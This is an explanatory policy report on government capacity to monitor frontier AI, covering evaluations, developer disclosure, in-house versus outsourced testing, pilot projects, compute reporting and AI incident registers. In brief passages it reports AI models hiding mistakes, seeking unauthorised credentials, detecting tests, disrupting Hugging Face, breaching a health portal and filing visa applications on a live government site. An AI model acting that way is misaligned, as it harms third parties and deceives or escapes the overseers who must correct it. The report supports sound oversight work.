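# In-house government capacity to monitor frontier AI

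## What governments need to know about frontier AI and who tells them now

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write software, summarise medical papers and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A few companies build nearly all of them, mostly in the United States and China. Governments need to know what these models can do in order to regulate them, protect hospitals and power grids from people who misuse the models, and try to plan for their effects on jobs. In-house capacity to monitor frontier AI is the staff, tools, computing power and data that a public body employs or owns, and can direct, to find this out. Most governments have little of it. At one point in 2023, the UK ministry responsible for AI employed a single frontier researcher, and officials in most countries still learn most of what they know from developers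 and outside researchers.

### What the decisions turn on

Regulators need to know whether a model is capable enough to fall under a rule, and whether its developer is complying. Officials responsible for cyber defence need to know whether a model can find and exploit flaws in the software their country runs on, and whether it helps attackers more than defenders. Biosecurity officials need to know whether it would give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. Labour ministries want to know which tasks employers hand to AI, how quickly, and who loses work. Research funders want to know which parts of the field are advancing and where their own country is weak.

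The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-commissioned survey by independent experts, describes how well such questions could be answered at the end of 2025. Much of the evidence came from companies. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because pre-deployment tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Some of the evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks comes from AI companies' own security analyses. It was still unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more. Early studies found no effect on overall employment but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. Employment statistics are public, but developers hold the records of what people use the models for.

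Governments can most easily get the information they need about AI when making decisions on research funding. Whittlestone and Clark (2021) pointed out in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that researchers post so much of their work as free preprints that a government can count and map it without any company's help. Foreign policy may be the hardest area because, as Pozniak and Sania (2026) observe in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, states hide how they use AI in diplomacy and intelligence, and vendors have commercial and contractual reasons to keep quiet about failures there. A foreign ministry can come to rely on a system that nobody has publicly tested for foreign policy work.

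### The basic terms, in one example

Suppose a health ministry worries that AI models will soon be able to break into the software its hospitals run. For this ministry, frontier AI means the few models that are currently best at breaking into software. This group excludes most chatbots on the market and will be different in a year.

Whittlestone and Clark define measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and their first step is choosing what to measure. By this definition, a ministry can measure without examining an AI model, for example by counting last year's cyber break-ins at hospitals and finding out in how many the attackers used an AI tool.

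An evaluation is one kind of measurement, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The ministry's engineers copy the hospital software, plant twenty known flaws in it, give a model one day and a fixed computing budget, and count the flaws it finds. In this example, it finds four.

Monitoring means repeating measurements over time so that changes show. *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), a study by Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute of how the UK government could do this, adds that the measurements must come in a common format. If the ministry runs the same test on each new leading model and the count goes from four to six to eleven, it learns that the count is rising, which the first result alone could not show. If somebody doubles the computing budget halfway through the series, the eleven may not be comparable with the earlier results.

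Horizon scanning is the systematic search for early signs of developments that may matter to policy later. For example, the ministry's test has one model working alone, but an analyst who reads preprints and incident reports might learn of groups of AI agents (models that act on a computer by themselves) dividing an attack between them. The existing test would not reveal that, so the ministry would need to write another.

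Governments had measured AI systems well before people talked about frontier models. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that many worked less well for some demographic groups than for others. Whittlestone and Clark count this as a periodic audit. They wanted a continuous stream of such results, and judged that no government was yet using measures of AI systematically.

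### Who supplies the information

Governments' first source of information is the developers, who usually publish a system card with a major model, describing how they trained and tested it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. It found that most of them report evaluations, though often with too little detail for an outsider to repeat the test. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so an official who reads a high score on a system card cannot tell whether the model worked out the answers or had been trained on them.

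Developers publish some model cards late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 weeks before it published safety results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card, according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* (2025). In China, the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 releases by nine leading developers between 2021 and September 2026, of which 31 had a published safety result for the specific model, according to The Indian Express's *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* (2026). The percentage is of limited use because it covers every release since 2021 and leaves out private tests, and SemiAnalysis made no matching count for American companies. The study's more useful finding is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control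 risks.

Non-profit evaluators such as METR, an American organisation that tests frontier models, give a second opinion, but they need the developer's permission to see anything unreleased. In October 2026 Reuters reported a dispute over what such evaluators may publish, which РБК-Украина summarised as *Контроль вместо безопасности* ("Control instead of safety"). Anthropic said that it keeps the right to comment on and approve the reports of new outside evaluators, who choose their own methods and draw their own conclusions. OpenAI said that it does not insist on editing whole texts but usually removes confidential material. In a report on an incident in which AI agents disrupted Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, OpenAI also changed the structure, tone and emphasis, though the researchers maintained that the main findings remained. More than 200 scientists and researchers have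 signed an open letter asking for evaluators to have full independence and wide access.

University groups publish yearly indexes, such as Wan and colleagues', which are careful but slow and depend on what companies make public. Consultants write commissioned studies, but they rely on the same public material unless a developer gives them access. Governments also convene experts for workshops or inquiries. Whittlestone and Clark considered this practice "too ad-hoc and slow", though they granted that it can be the best method when very little is known or a field has just changed abruptly. They argued that without continuous monitoring, officials will often not know which experts to call, or about what.

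A few governments now have technical units. The largest can test models, but they are small compared with the companies they study. The US unit, until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

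### Why the knowledge sits outside government

The plainest reason is that companies own most of the notable models. Of the 95 notable AI models that the research group Epoch AI listed for 2025, companies produced 87 and universities one, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. Epoch AI selects models for the list rather than counting every one, but the gap is too large to depend on where it drew the line. The company that trains a model holds its parameters, controls the computers that run it and, unless it lets others download the model, sees what people ask of it.

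Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars in data, computing power and talent. Training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. The American unit's annual budget, including salaries, is a few per cent of the cost of developing one such system. A public body that wants to hire people who have trained these models must compete with employers who spend on this scale.

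Outsiders may also be unable to see the best models. In 2021 Whittlestone and Clark assumed that governments would test what any customer could buy, and they explicitly did not ask for privileged access to companies' internal work. That approach now covers less of the frontier. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer the public. TRT Haber's *Axios* (2026), a Turkish summary of an Axios story based on unnamed sources, describes the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI as far more advanced than their public ones. Officials cannot check that claim using public information.

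A further reason is that the best systems improve from month to month, while major legislation takes years to draft, negotiate and put into force. If a committee is briefed when work on a bill begins, that briefing will probably cover an older generation of models by the time the committee votes.

AI developers also disclose less than they used to, and GPT-4 is the standard example. When OpenAI released it in March 2023, the technical report left out the model's size, the hardware and computing power used for training, how the dataset was built and the training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that this may be a good reason, since the details could help competitors copy the model or speed the spread of dangerous capabilities. But it objects that a private company then decides whether to share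 such facts, and governments have to choose a policy response without them.

OpenAI's choice has since become common practice. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of the most resource-intensive recent models. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. Outsiders can still estimate training compute from the hardware or from a model's test scores, but they can't tell from such an estimate what was in the data.

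The transparency index of Wan and colleagues comes closest to showing a trend over time. Its average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Part of the fall must come from changes in method, because the team rewrote the indicators, added new companies and had to gather the facts itself for six companies. Among companies with scores in both years, Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between two and six points, which could be noise. OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37, which is harder to dismiss. Some companies also stopped disclosing particular facts. For example, AI21 Labs, one of the more open companies, gave figures for training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies were most secretive about training data, training compute, usage and economic impact, and the labour ministry needs the last two to answer its question.

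Laws have begun to require some of this, with modest results so far. The EU AI Act obliges developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no summaries from the leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, as of March 2026. Four of the five summaries available for review met the paper's standard, and some of the best came from small open-source teams, so the work involved is unlikely to be the obstacle. California has required a "high-level summary" of training data since January 2026, but Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* notes that the statute does not define how much detail is enough, and companies regard much of that detail as a trade secret.

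Some companies have become more open about incidents and internal use. In one week of September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents in which its models had hidden mistakes, sought unauthorised credentials or otherwise misbehaved, and Anthropic published figures on how much of its own research its Claude models now lead. Each company chose what to count and could stop publishing this information. Scripps News, which covered both disclosures in *AI is now building its own successor* (2026), reported that no industry-wide disclosure standard exists.

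### The evidence dilemma

Even with full disclosure, policymakers would face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", because AI capabilities change quickly while evidence about their effects emerges slowly. Acting early risks entrenching ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed to harm.

Part of the dilemma comes from information asymmetry, meaning that developers know much more about their systems than the governments responsible for overseeing them. A developer knows what it trained a model on, which safety problems came up and how the model did in internal tests. The rest comes from gaps in the science that affect developers too. They cannot reliably explain why a model gives a particular output, and tests before release are a poor guide to behaviour afterwards, especially now that models can often detect when they are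 being tested. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same. Harm of that sort shows up only when people use the models, and the companies hold the data on that use.

Rules based on training compute show the risk of regulating early. Some current rules attach extra duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found that models can also improve greatly by computing for longer when they answer, and a threshold based on training does not count that computing power.

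The risk of waiting is harder to illustrate, because the harm has to happen first. Bengio and colleagues judged, from evidence predating December 2025, that the AI systems of the time lacked the capabilities to escape human control permanently. In September 2026, according to The Indian Express, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. A single breach is far from permanent loss of control, and the experts' judgement may well have been right when they made it. But an Australian official could not have relied on it to predict how agents would behave nine months later.

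## Deciding what to do in-house and what to leave to outside experts

A government that wants better evidence can have its own staff gather it, pay outsiders to do so, or use what others already publish. Whittlestone and Clark argued that governments should play the central role themselves. Clark co-founded Anthropic and works in the industry that governments would be monitoring.

### The case for in-house work

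They start from the premise, which few people dispute, that governments need regular information about AI to govern it. They give three reasons for producing this information in-house: the results will fit policy better, public servants will learn to analyse advanced technology, and the government will own reusable tools, so it will depend less on third parties. The Ada Lovelace Institute added in 2023 that commercial interests may determine what outside providers report.

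The claim that in-house measurement fits policy needs is plausible. If the people who measure work near the people who make policy, they can get a minister's question within a day and ask her what she meant. But sharing an employer doesn't guarantee this. Whittlestone and Clark warn of a "measurement body" that has no link to the right parts of government and produces information that no decision needs. A contractor with a good brief can also produce results that fit. So this premise shows that government should decide what questions the tests answer, but not that it should employ the people who run them.

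The claim about skill supports hiring more strongly. Staff who test AI systems can also advise other departments and discuss technical matters directly with companies and academics. Clark (2023), in *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?*, says that officials without technical ability get "brainwashed by technical industry actors" or write papers too general to use. *Position* (2024), a paper on technical research and talent in AI governance, warns that a shortage of both could make policies counterproductive, for instance if rules on registering AI systems are badly designed. When a contract ends, the government keeps the report, but the contractor's staff take most of what they learned with them. Public employees can leave too, so the benefit of hiring lasts only as long as enough of them stay.

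Reusable infrastructure gives in-house monitoring an advantage over trackers run by outsiders. Some of the trackers that the Ada Lovelace Institute surveyed in 2023 had already stopped operating. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, relied on news stories and users' reports, so it probably caught dramatic failures more often than small, persistent ones. Pozniak and Sania point out that a government that buys services from a company can become so entangled with it, for example through shared data pipelines, that it struggles to switch.

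In-house staff do not end this dependence, however, because they still need developers to give them access to models. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) reported that testing by the new British and American AI safety institutes relied on voluntary commitments by companies. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found that government agencies and outside evaluators mostly tested models with the safeguards already on, possibly because they could not get earlier versions. Such tests may understate what a model can do for someone who removes the safeguards. Government staff have a different employer from private evaluators, but they may be given the same version of a model to test.

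The Ada Lovelace Institute's argument about commercial interests combines two problems. The first is company secrecy. Its main example is OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4, but an in-house unit without legal powers would have learned no more. The second is that outside evaluators may slant what they report, and the evidence for this is mostly about their incentives. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. It cites Enron and Wirecard, whose failures showed what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. The dispute over OpenAI's edits to the Hugging Face report is closer to direct evidence, though it doesn't prove a slant.

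The institute's argument is stronger on what only a government can do. A government can legally require developers to report training data and computing power in a standard form. It can ask cloud providers to share information on heavy users. Companies may also trust it with commercial secrets they would never give a university. These powers are of little use without staff who know what to ask for and can interpret the answers.

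### Objections and replies

Many people doubt that governments can attract the right experts. Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Freedman write in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* that the people who understand AI best are overwhelmingly those who build and sell it. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that most governments struggle to build and keep enough expertise, and to adapt it as model designs change.

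This is a good reason not to compete with companies at training models, but Clark's proposed taskforce only needed people who could run models and question them. He thought an API, the connection through which paying customers send requests to a model, would be enough for about 90% of the work. For some questions, the best experts are already in government. For example, only people with security clearance can check whether a model's advice on a weapon goes beyond what is public. There is also some evidence from sceptics that state teams are good enough to be useful. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that the British and American institutes found safety problems before release which the developers then fixed, though this doesn't show how many problems the institutes missed.

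Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) say in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that cost is the main drawback of state-run work. They add that public agencies tend to be cautious with taxpayers' money, while start-ups can risk money on a test method that may fail. But a small unit need not be expensive. Clark's staffing plan for the British taskforce calls for 15 to 20 people, who would rent computers from a commercial cloud. Whittlestone and Clark's cheapest option gives extra money to teams in existing agencies that already do similar work, without creating a new body. Testing every leading model for several kinds of danger costs far more, so a government with little money should start with fewer questions.

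The worry about duplication seems right for some tasks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that thousands of outsiders are willing to evaluate AI risks, far more than any internal or contracted team could employ, and that they have more varied backgrounds. Clark largely accepted the worry for studies of social impact and for general reports on the state of the field. He gave both a lower priority because universities, think tanks and companies already produced them, and he warned that the general reports can feel like policy work while having little effect.

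Duplication is less of a concern when a government is about to act on a result. Methods for testing AI are immature, and Thurnherr and colleagues see value in several independent groups repeating the same evaluation. If two groups get different answers about whether a model can help build a weapon, the ministry learns that the test may be unreliable. Outsiders also need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, so there may be no earlier work to duplicate.

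The objection that in-house monitors face political pressure is harder to answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* prefers private auditors partly because governments already make and enforce the rules and run national security policy, so giving them the audits as well would concentrate power over AI oversight. Whittlestone and Clark had assumed that a government function with a mandate would last longer than a think tank's project. The American unit still exists, but it has since stopped publishing its research.

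Paying outsiders who can repeat the unit's tests and publish what they find is a better safeguard against pressure on the unit than public accountability, because the unit is then never the only source. Defenders of public bodies usually argue that these bodies are accountable to the public and companies are not. Thurnherr and colleagues use this argument to give government a bigger role where both companies and private evaluators have other incentives. But accountability normally runs through ministers, who may be the people applying the pressure.

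Others fear that a body set up to watch the industry will end up controlling it. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, advises policymakers to avoid establishing a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused. The advice concerns rules for automated AI research, but it also applies to a monitoring unit with legal powers. Whittlestone and Clark expected better information to lead to less control, since a government that notices a problem early can often use a lighter tool than regulation.

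Their own paper gives the critics some support, however. It lists influence over the industry as an aim, pursued through publicly ranking AI systems and testing whether they obey the law. Two years later, the Ada Lovelace Institute suggested a legal duty to disclose information about the riskiest systems. So the supporters of monitoring do expect it to lead to some control. But so far, monitoring has not automatically led to control. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes a state that is building capacity to evaluate AI faster than it is creating duties to undergo evaluation. Legal powers to demand information normally need legislation, and opponents can contest each power when it is proposed.

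### The hybrid model

Whittlestone and Clark recommended a hybrid in which government sets the objectives and keeps the core infrastructure, meaning the combined datasets, search tools and indexes. Universities, companies and non-profits do part of the work under contracts or grants, using the government's data where they need it. For example, officials could decide which advances in image generation matter for policy, then pay researchers to read the papers and judge how fast the field is moving. Bodies with close links to government, such as Britain's National Physical Laboratory or MITRE in the United States, could provide some of the expertise.

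In the health ministry's test of hospital software with planted flaws, the hybrid means that the ministry chooses the software and keeps the list of flaws and all past results, while a security company writes the program that runs the test. If the ministry later changes contractor, the new one can run the same test on a new model and compare the scores. If the first contractor owned the list, the ministry would have to start the series again.

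Clark (2023), in *Information Markets and AI Development*, developed the idea into a proposal for technical observatories, which would use the AI field's own metrics to improve government oversight. He observed that researchers already use these metrics to regulate themselves informally, and suggested that governments could build infrastructure to monitor AI publications and link it to policymaking. He wanted everybody to measure more, and then to coordinate that measurement with what regulators need. An observatory would have to keep replacing its metrics, because benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare models, were losing their relevance faster and faster. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AISIs’ Roles in Domestic and International Governance* summarises a workshop whose participants gave government AI safety institutes a similar job, coordinating third parties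 as well as testing models themselves.

Some proposals leave much more to the private sector. Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that public authorities struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones, and that relying on industry for standards leaves value judgements to unelected people. They propose that governments license private regulators and require companies to buy oversight from one of them. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends audits that are "predominantly private in execution but publicly overseen". Illinois has taken a step in this direction. A provision of the state's bill SB 315, quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

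These schemes would reduce a government's work but would not remove the need for technical staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* expects public authorities to set minimum standards for auditors, accredit or supervise them, and impose consequences when an audit is negligent or misleading. An agency can hardly recognise a negligent audit if nobody on its staff could have done part of it. An audit also checks only whether one company keeps its promises and obeys the rules, so a labour ministry couldn't use it to find out which jobs are changing.

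### Own, buy or borrow

A government owns a task when its own employees do the work with tools it controls. It buys a task when it pays an outsider but sets the question and keeps the results. It borrows when it uses work that others have published, after checking how they did it.

Thurnherr and colleagues offer criteria for choosing who should develop an evaluation, including how rare the expertise is, how sensitive the information is, how soon the government needs an answer and how much access to the model the work requires. They also cite a study of auditing in nine other industries, where public bodies or auditors they appointed did more of the work when risks were high and information was sensitive. Too much public involvement could make the system less efficient. These considerations suggest the following division of common monitoring tasks.

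| Task | Choice | Reason | When to choose differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models against classified threats | Own | Few outsiders can see the secret material needed to judge the answers | Buy the unclassified parts; Thurnherr and colleagues note that much biological testing needs no clearance |
| Checking a developer's safety claims | Own a small capacity | The developer gains from a favourable answer | Borrow if independent groups have already repeated the test |
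| Keeping core datasets and past results | Own | The government loses its trend data if a supplier leaves with them | Let outsiders hold copies if privacy and security allow |
| Tracking public benchmarks | Borrow | Universities and non-profits already collect the scores | Own if a score will trigger a government decision or the tracker may close |
| Writing general reports on the field | Borrow | Clark saw many others doing this already | Buy a short supplement on national questions |
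| Studying social impact | Buy | The work needs several disciplines, and government has no clear advantage in it | Own the parts that use confidential tax or health records |
| Building test software | Buy, but keep the code | Specialist engineers may be hard to employ permanently | Own any part that would reveal secret test questions |
| Developing an urgent new test | Buy from whoever is quickest | A late result may be useless | Own if the test needs classified information |
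| Auditing a company's compliance | Leave to accredited auditors, whom the company pays | Audits need many staff and long access to the company | Own if auditors depend on too few clients |

The choice between in-house staff and outside experts is hardest for test software. Clark wanted the government to employ three engineers to build the system that runs the models, mostly from open-source software, and a fourth to look after the tests. A unit that plans to test every new model should probably employ its own engineers too, because it will need to change the software constantly. A ministry that runs one test a year can hire a contractor, as long as someone on its staff can understand and rerun the code.

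### The 2021 predictions, five years on

Whittlestone and Clark made three predictions about what would happen if governments did not build this capacity. These predictions are hard to test because some governments have since built part of it. Comparing countries with and without a monitoring unit doesn't help much, because they mostly use the same models.

The first prediction was that companies would exploit the lack of monitoring to deploy technology that harms third parties, and that governments would lack the tools to respond. The disruption of Hugging Face and the reported breach of an Australian health portal harmed third parties, but neither shows that a company deliberately took advantage of weak monitoring. There is stronger support for the prediction about tools. As late as September 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reported that most third-party evaluators had no access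 to developers' live internal systems, which makes it hard for them to judge whether a company's safeguards work. However, the fixes that followed British and American government tests are evidence that governments had some tools.

Their second prediction was that governments would fall further behind companies in what they know, be surprised by deployments, and as a result pass hurried and imprecise laws. The knowledge gap has probably widened, because some leading developers now disclose much less. The AI Disclosures Project (2025) contrasted this with American securities law, which requires companies to report material risks annually, quarterly and after important events. It said that no such standards cover the centre of the AI market.

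The prediction about lawmaking has been less accurate. Some laws are imprecise, such as California's rule on training-data summaries, but critics have more often complained that lawmaking is too slow than that it is too hasty. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worried in an essay that early policy actions were at least a year behind the technology. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes a summer in which a bipartisan American bill raised the possibility of government shutting down dangerous AI systems. The bill may turn out to be the hurried reaction that Whittlestone and Clark had in mind, but it is not yet law.

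They also predicted that other interests would fill the gap, most likely through privately funded measurement schemes with narrow commercial ends. Private money has arrived. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers, has published best practices for outside assessment. Amodei's essay came with a legislative proposal on testing frontier models, and Anthropic intended to support the proposal with substantial funds. It is less clear whether this money serves narrow ends. Universities and non-profits also fill much of the gap, and a company's proposal for testing may be good policy.

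The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of one governance framework, objects that the framework treats established companies as indispensable partners rather than as parties to regulate. The framework also calls for institutions to track recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, although there is no agreed way to measure it. Developers hold most of the relevant data, so the first workable measure may well come from one of them. Governments will need technical staff to judge that measure and work out what it omits.

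## Choosing and running a first pilot project

Whittlestone and Clark advise governments to start with pilot projects, as does the Ada Lovelace Institute. A pilot project is a small, time-limited monitoring exercise that answers one policy question for a named user in government. The alternative is to set up a large monitoring body and then decide what it should measure.

Whittlestone and Clark want a pilot to have a known user from the start, so that its findings are used. Its staff can then see how findings reach decision-makers and what delays them. They also learn on the job and build tools that later projects can reuse, and a finance ministry can see a finished result before it pays for more. The Ada Lovelace Institute was also concerned about delay. In March 2023 the UK government had proposed new central teams to support AI regulators, but even the first versions were more than a year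 away, whereas a few analysts could start at once.

A successful pilot is only modest evidence that a large unit would work, because three keen analysts who answer to one interested official may do well for reasons that disappear when fifty people serve ten departments. A failure is more informative, provided that the pilot had enough staff and money. The Ada Lovelace Institute lists this among its conditions for a good pilot, along with a clear scope, realistic ambitions and a specific policy problem.

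### The eight pilots proposed in 2021

Whittlestone and Clark matched eight policy challenges with a pilot for each. They involve four kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Policy challenge | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping research and resources | Reducing harmful bias in models | Survey AI datasets, find out whom they leave out, and pay for new data to fill the gaps |
| Mapping research and resources | Knowing how competitive the country is in AI | Analyse research papers and technical results to find strengths and weaknesses |
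| Mapping research and resources | Knowing which companies to regulate and where to intervene | Track who controls talent, computing power and data |
| Improving tests | Following progress in a field that matters for policy, such as industrial robots | Hold competitions |
| Improving tests | Speeding up commercial use | Fund better ways to assess AI in commercially important fields |
| Tracking use | Understanding how AI may change jobs | Track the use of AI for particular economically important tasks |
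| Tracking use | Understanding adoption in each sector | Count the AI systems in use, sector by sector |
| Recording harm | Keeping policymakers aware of harms | Collect concrete cases of harm across the country |

Analysts can do much of the mapping from public information. The European Commission's AI Watch project was already close to the competitiveness pilot. It published a yearly index of research, industry and technology, with dashboards on national strategies and investment across the EU. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought AI Watch suited policymakers because the Commission's own research service ran it. But the dashboards did not use live data, and the project concentrated on Europe. A government that fears falling behind the United States or China would need a wider comparison.

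It may be better to build a test set than to survey public datasets. Developers now disclose so little about their training data that a survey would miss much of what the leading models learned from. Whittlestone and Clark give the example of a test set of recordings in different regional accents. With these recordings, a government can check how well a speech recognition system serves each region without knowing what the developer trained it on.

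Competitions can both measure progress and encourage it. From 2015 to 2017, Amazon ran a yearly contest in which robots picked items off shelves and stowed them. Whittlestone and Clark believed Amazon then ended it because progress had been slower than the company hoped. For a monitoring unit, slow progress would have been a useful finding. Software competitions also cost less to run than robot competitions, because robots break and need a physical test site. The American defence research agency DARPA has since run the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built AI systems to find and repair flaws in open-source software. The finalists released their systems for others to use.

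A NIST project is similar to the pilot on assessment methods. In July 2026 NIST launched a testbed programme that evaluates models on sequestered data, which developers never see and so can't use for training, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Researchers outside government can also build on such work. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 academic study, drew on a dataset and a method that NIST had developed. It found that commercial systems for analysing faces worked better for some genders and skin types than for others, and IBM updated its systems in response.

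One of Britain's two partial ways of seeing where organisations use AI is an observatory that tracks AI adoption and risk in public companies' annual reports. It is sponsored by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models. The observatory concentrates on critical national infrastructure and was still in beta when Whittaker described it in *How do UK companies report on AI adoption, risks and harms?* Annual reports contain what companies choose to tell investors, which may differ from what their staff do. State hospitals are not public companies, so our health ministry would learn little about them from this source.

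British government departments publish details of their own algorithmic tools on a standard form. The minister Ian Murray pointed to this form when asked in Parliament in February 2026 whether there was a register of AI systems across government, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). The form covers only tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public, so it would not give a full count.

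Tracking how AI changes jobs is hard because two firms that report using AI may use it for quite different tasks. The Ada Lovelace Institute observed in 2023 that many reports had examined AI's potential effect on work, and it thought government and the national statistics office were best placed to find out whether the predictions were coming true. A pilot could cover one occupation, such as translation, and ask employers which tasks they had handed to AI.

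### Compute, training runs and reports from developers

The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed three pilots in 2023. One is a national register of AI harms, much like Whittlestone and Clark's. The other two concern computing power and the training of new models.

For the compute pilot, analysts would combine company accounts, import duties, export-control records and information volunteered by companies to estimate how much compute AI uses and will need. The institute chose compute because it is easier to monitor than data or talent, and because the heaviest users are likely to be building the most capable models. It warned that compute could become a poorer guide to capability if developers learned to build capable models with less of it. The pilot would also cover the compute used to run models, which thresholds based on training compute leave out.

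The institute also wanted the government to ask companies for notice before they begin a large training run. It admitted that nobody yet knew how much time a government would need to prepare or what it could do with the warning. This is a serious weakness in a pilot, because notice doesn't help officials unless they have a decision to make.

Governments soon wrote this idea into binding rules. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required American companies to report on the training of the most compute-intensive models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model reaches a set amount of training compute, or when they know that it will.

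*Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, by Mulani and Whittlestone, sets out a voluntary scheme in more detail. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published it in June 2023, after interviews with British officials, policy researchers and staff at leading AI companies. Companies would send the government a "training run report" on each new model above some level of compute or general ability, and update it before and during training and before and after release. Ideally, they would notify the government at least a month before training began and again at least a month before release.

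The report would have two main parts. In the first, the company would list every evaluation it had run and the results, including tests for dangerous abilities such as cyberattack and weapon design. In the second, it would give the amount of compute, the training time, and the number, type and location of the chips. One policy manager and two technical experts could run the scheme. They would pass recommendations to regulators, standards bodies and national security planners.

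The scheme, unlike Whittlestone's 2021 proposal with Clark, depends on information that ordinary customers don't get. A few days before it was published, three leading companies had promised the British government early access to their models. Mulani and Whittlestone argued that this access could not replace the reports, because the government could not run some of the companies' tests, access to a model does not reveal some facts about it (such as the compute used), and a report can arrive before the model is finished.

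The British testing unit, which began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, did get early access and has examined models before release. But a unit that first sees a model shortly before release may have missed months when the company was already using the model internally, so the argument for earlier reports remains strong.

The scheme's designers recognised that a company that must share bad test results may decide to run fewer tests. They suggested promising companies that the government would use the information only in agreed ways, and possibly protecting them from liability. They also made reporting voluntary and directed reports to a single office, partly to limit the burden. This makes the scheme easier to start, but a company with something to hide can stay out.

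### Registers of AI harm

The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted a national register to improve on the AI Incident Database by adding cases that regulators know about but do not publish. It cited a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, 96% of whom agreed that frontier developers should report safety incidents and near misses to the state.

Similar proposals followed in several countries. In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, asked the science ministry to consider a pilot database of AI incidents. In the United States, the Future Society, a non-profit, wanted a national database like those for aviation accidents and faulty medical devices (Bloomberg Government, *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, 2025). The office of India's chief scientific adviser suggested a database that would take reports from public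 bodies, companies, researchers and civil society (Aryan, *Govt should consider national database for AI incidents*, 2026).

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, already runs an international monitor of AI incidents to give policymakers evidence. Its database held about 10,000 incidents recorded by news outlets since 2014 when the Centre for Long-Term Resilience called for a UK system to record AI incidents, according to Computing's *UK needs system to record AI misuse and mistakes, says thinktank*. The incident numbers on the front page of the AI Incident Database, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, had reached only 1,697 by September 2026. A private German register started with 25,824 records from seven collections, including both of these, but Heute's *Wenn KI versagt* ("When AI fails") points out that several records may describe the same event. The totals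 depend heavily on what each collection accepts, so none is a good estimate of how often AI causes harm.

The United States took a more official step in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website when the practice form it was meant to fill in failed to load. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process. On 16 October, NIST and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices, which include channels for reporting incidents and near misses to them.

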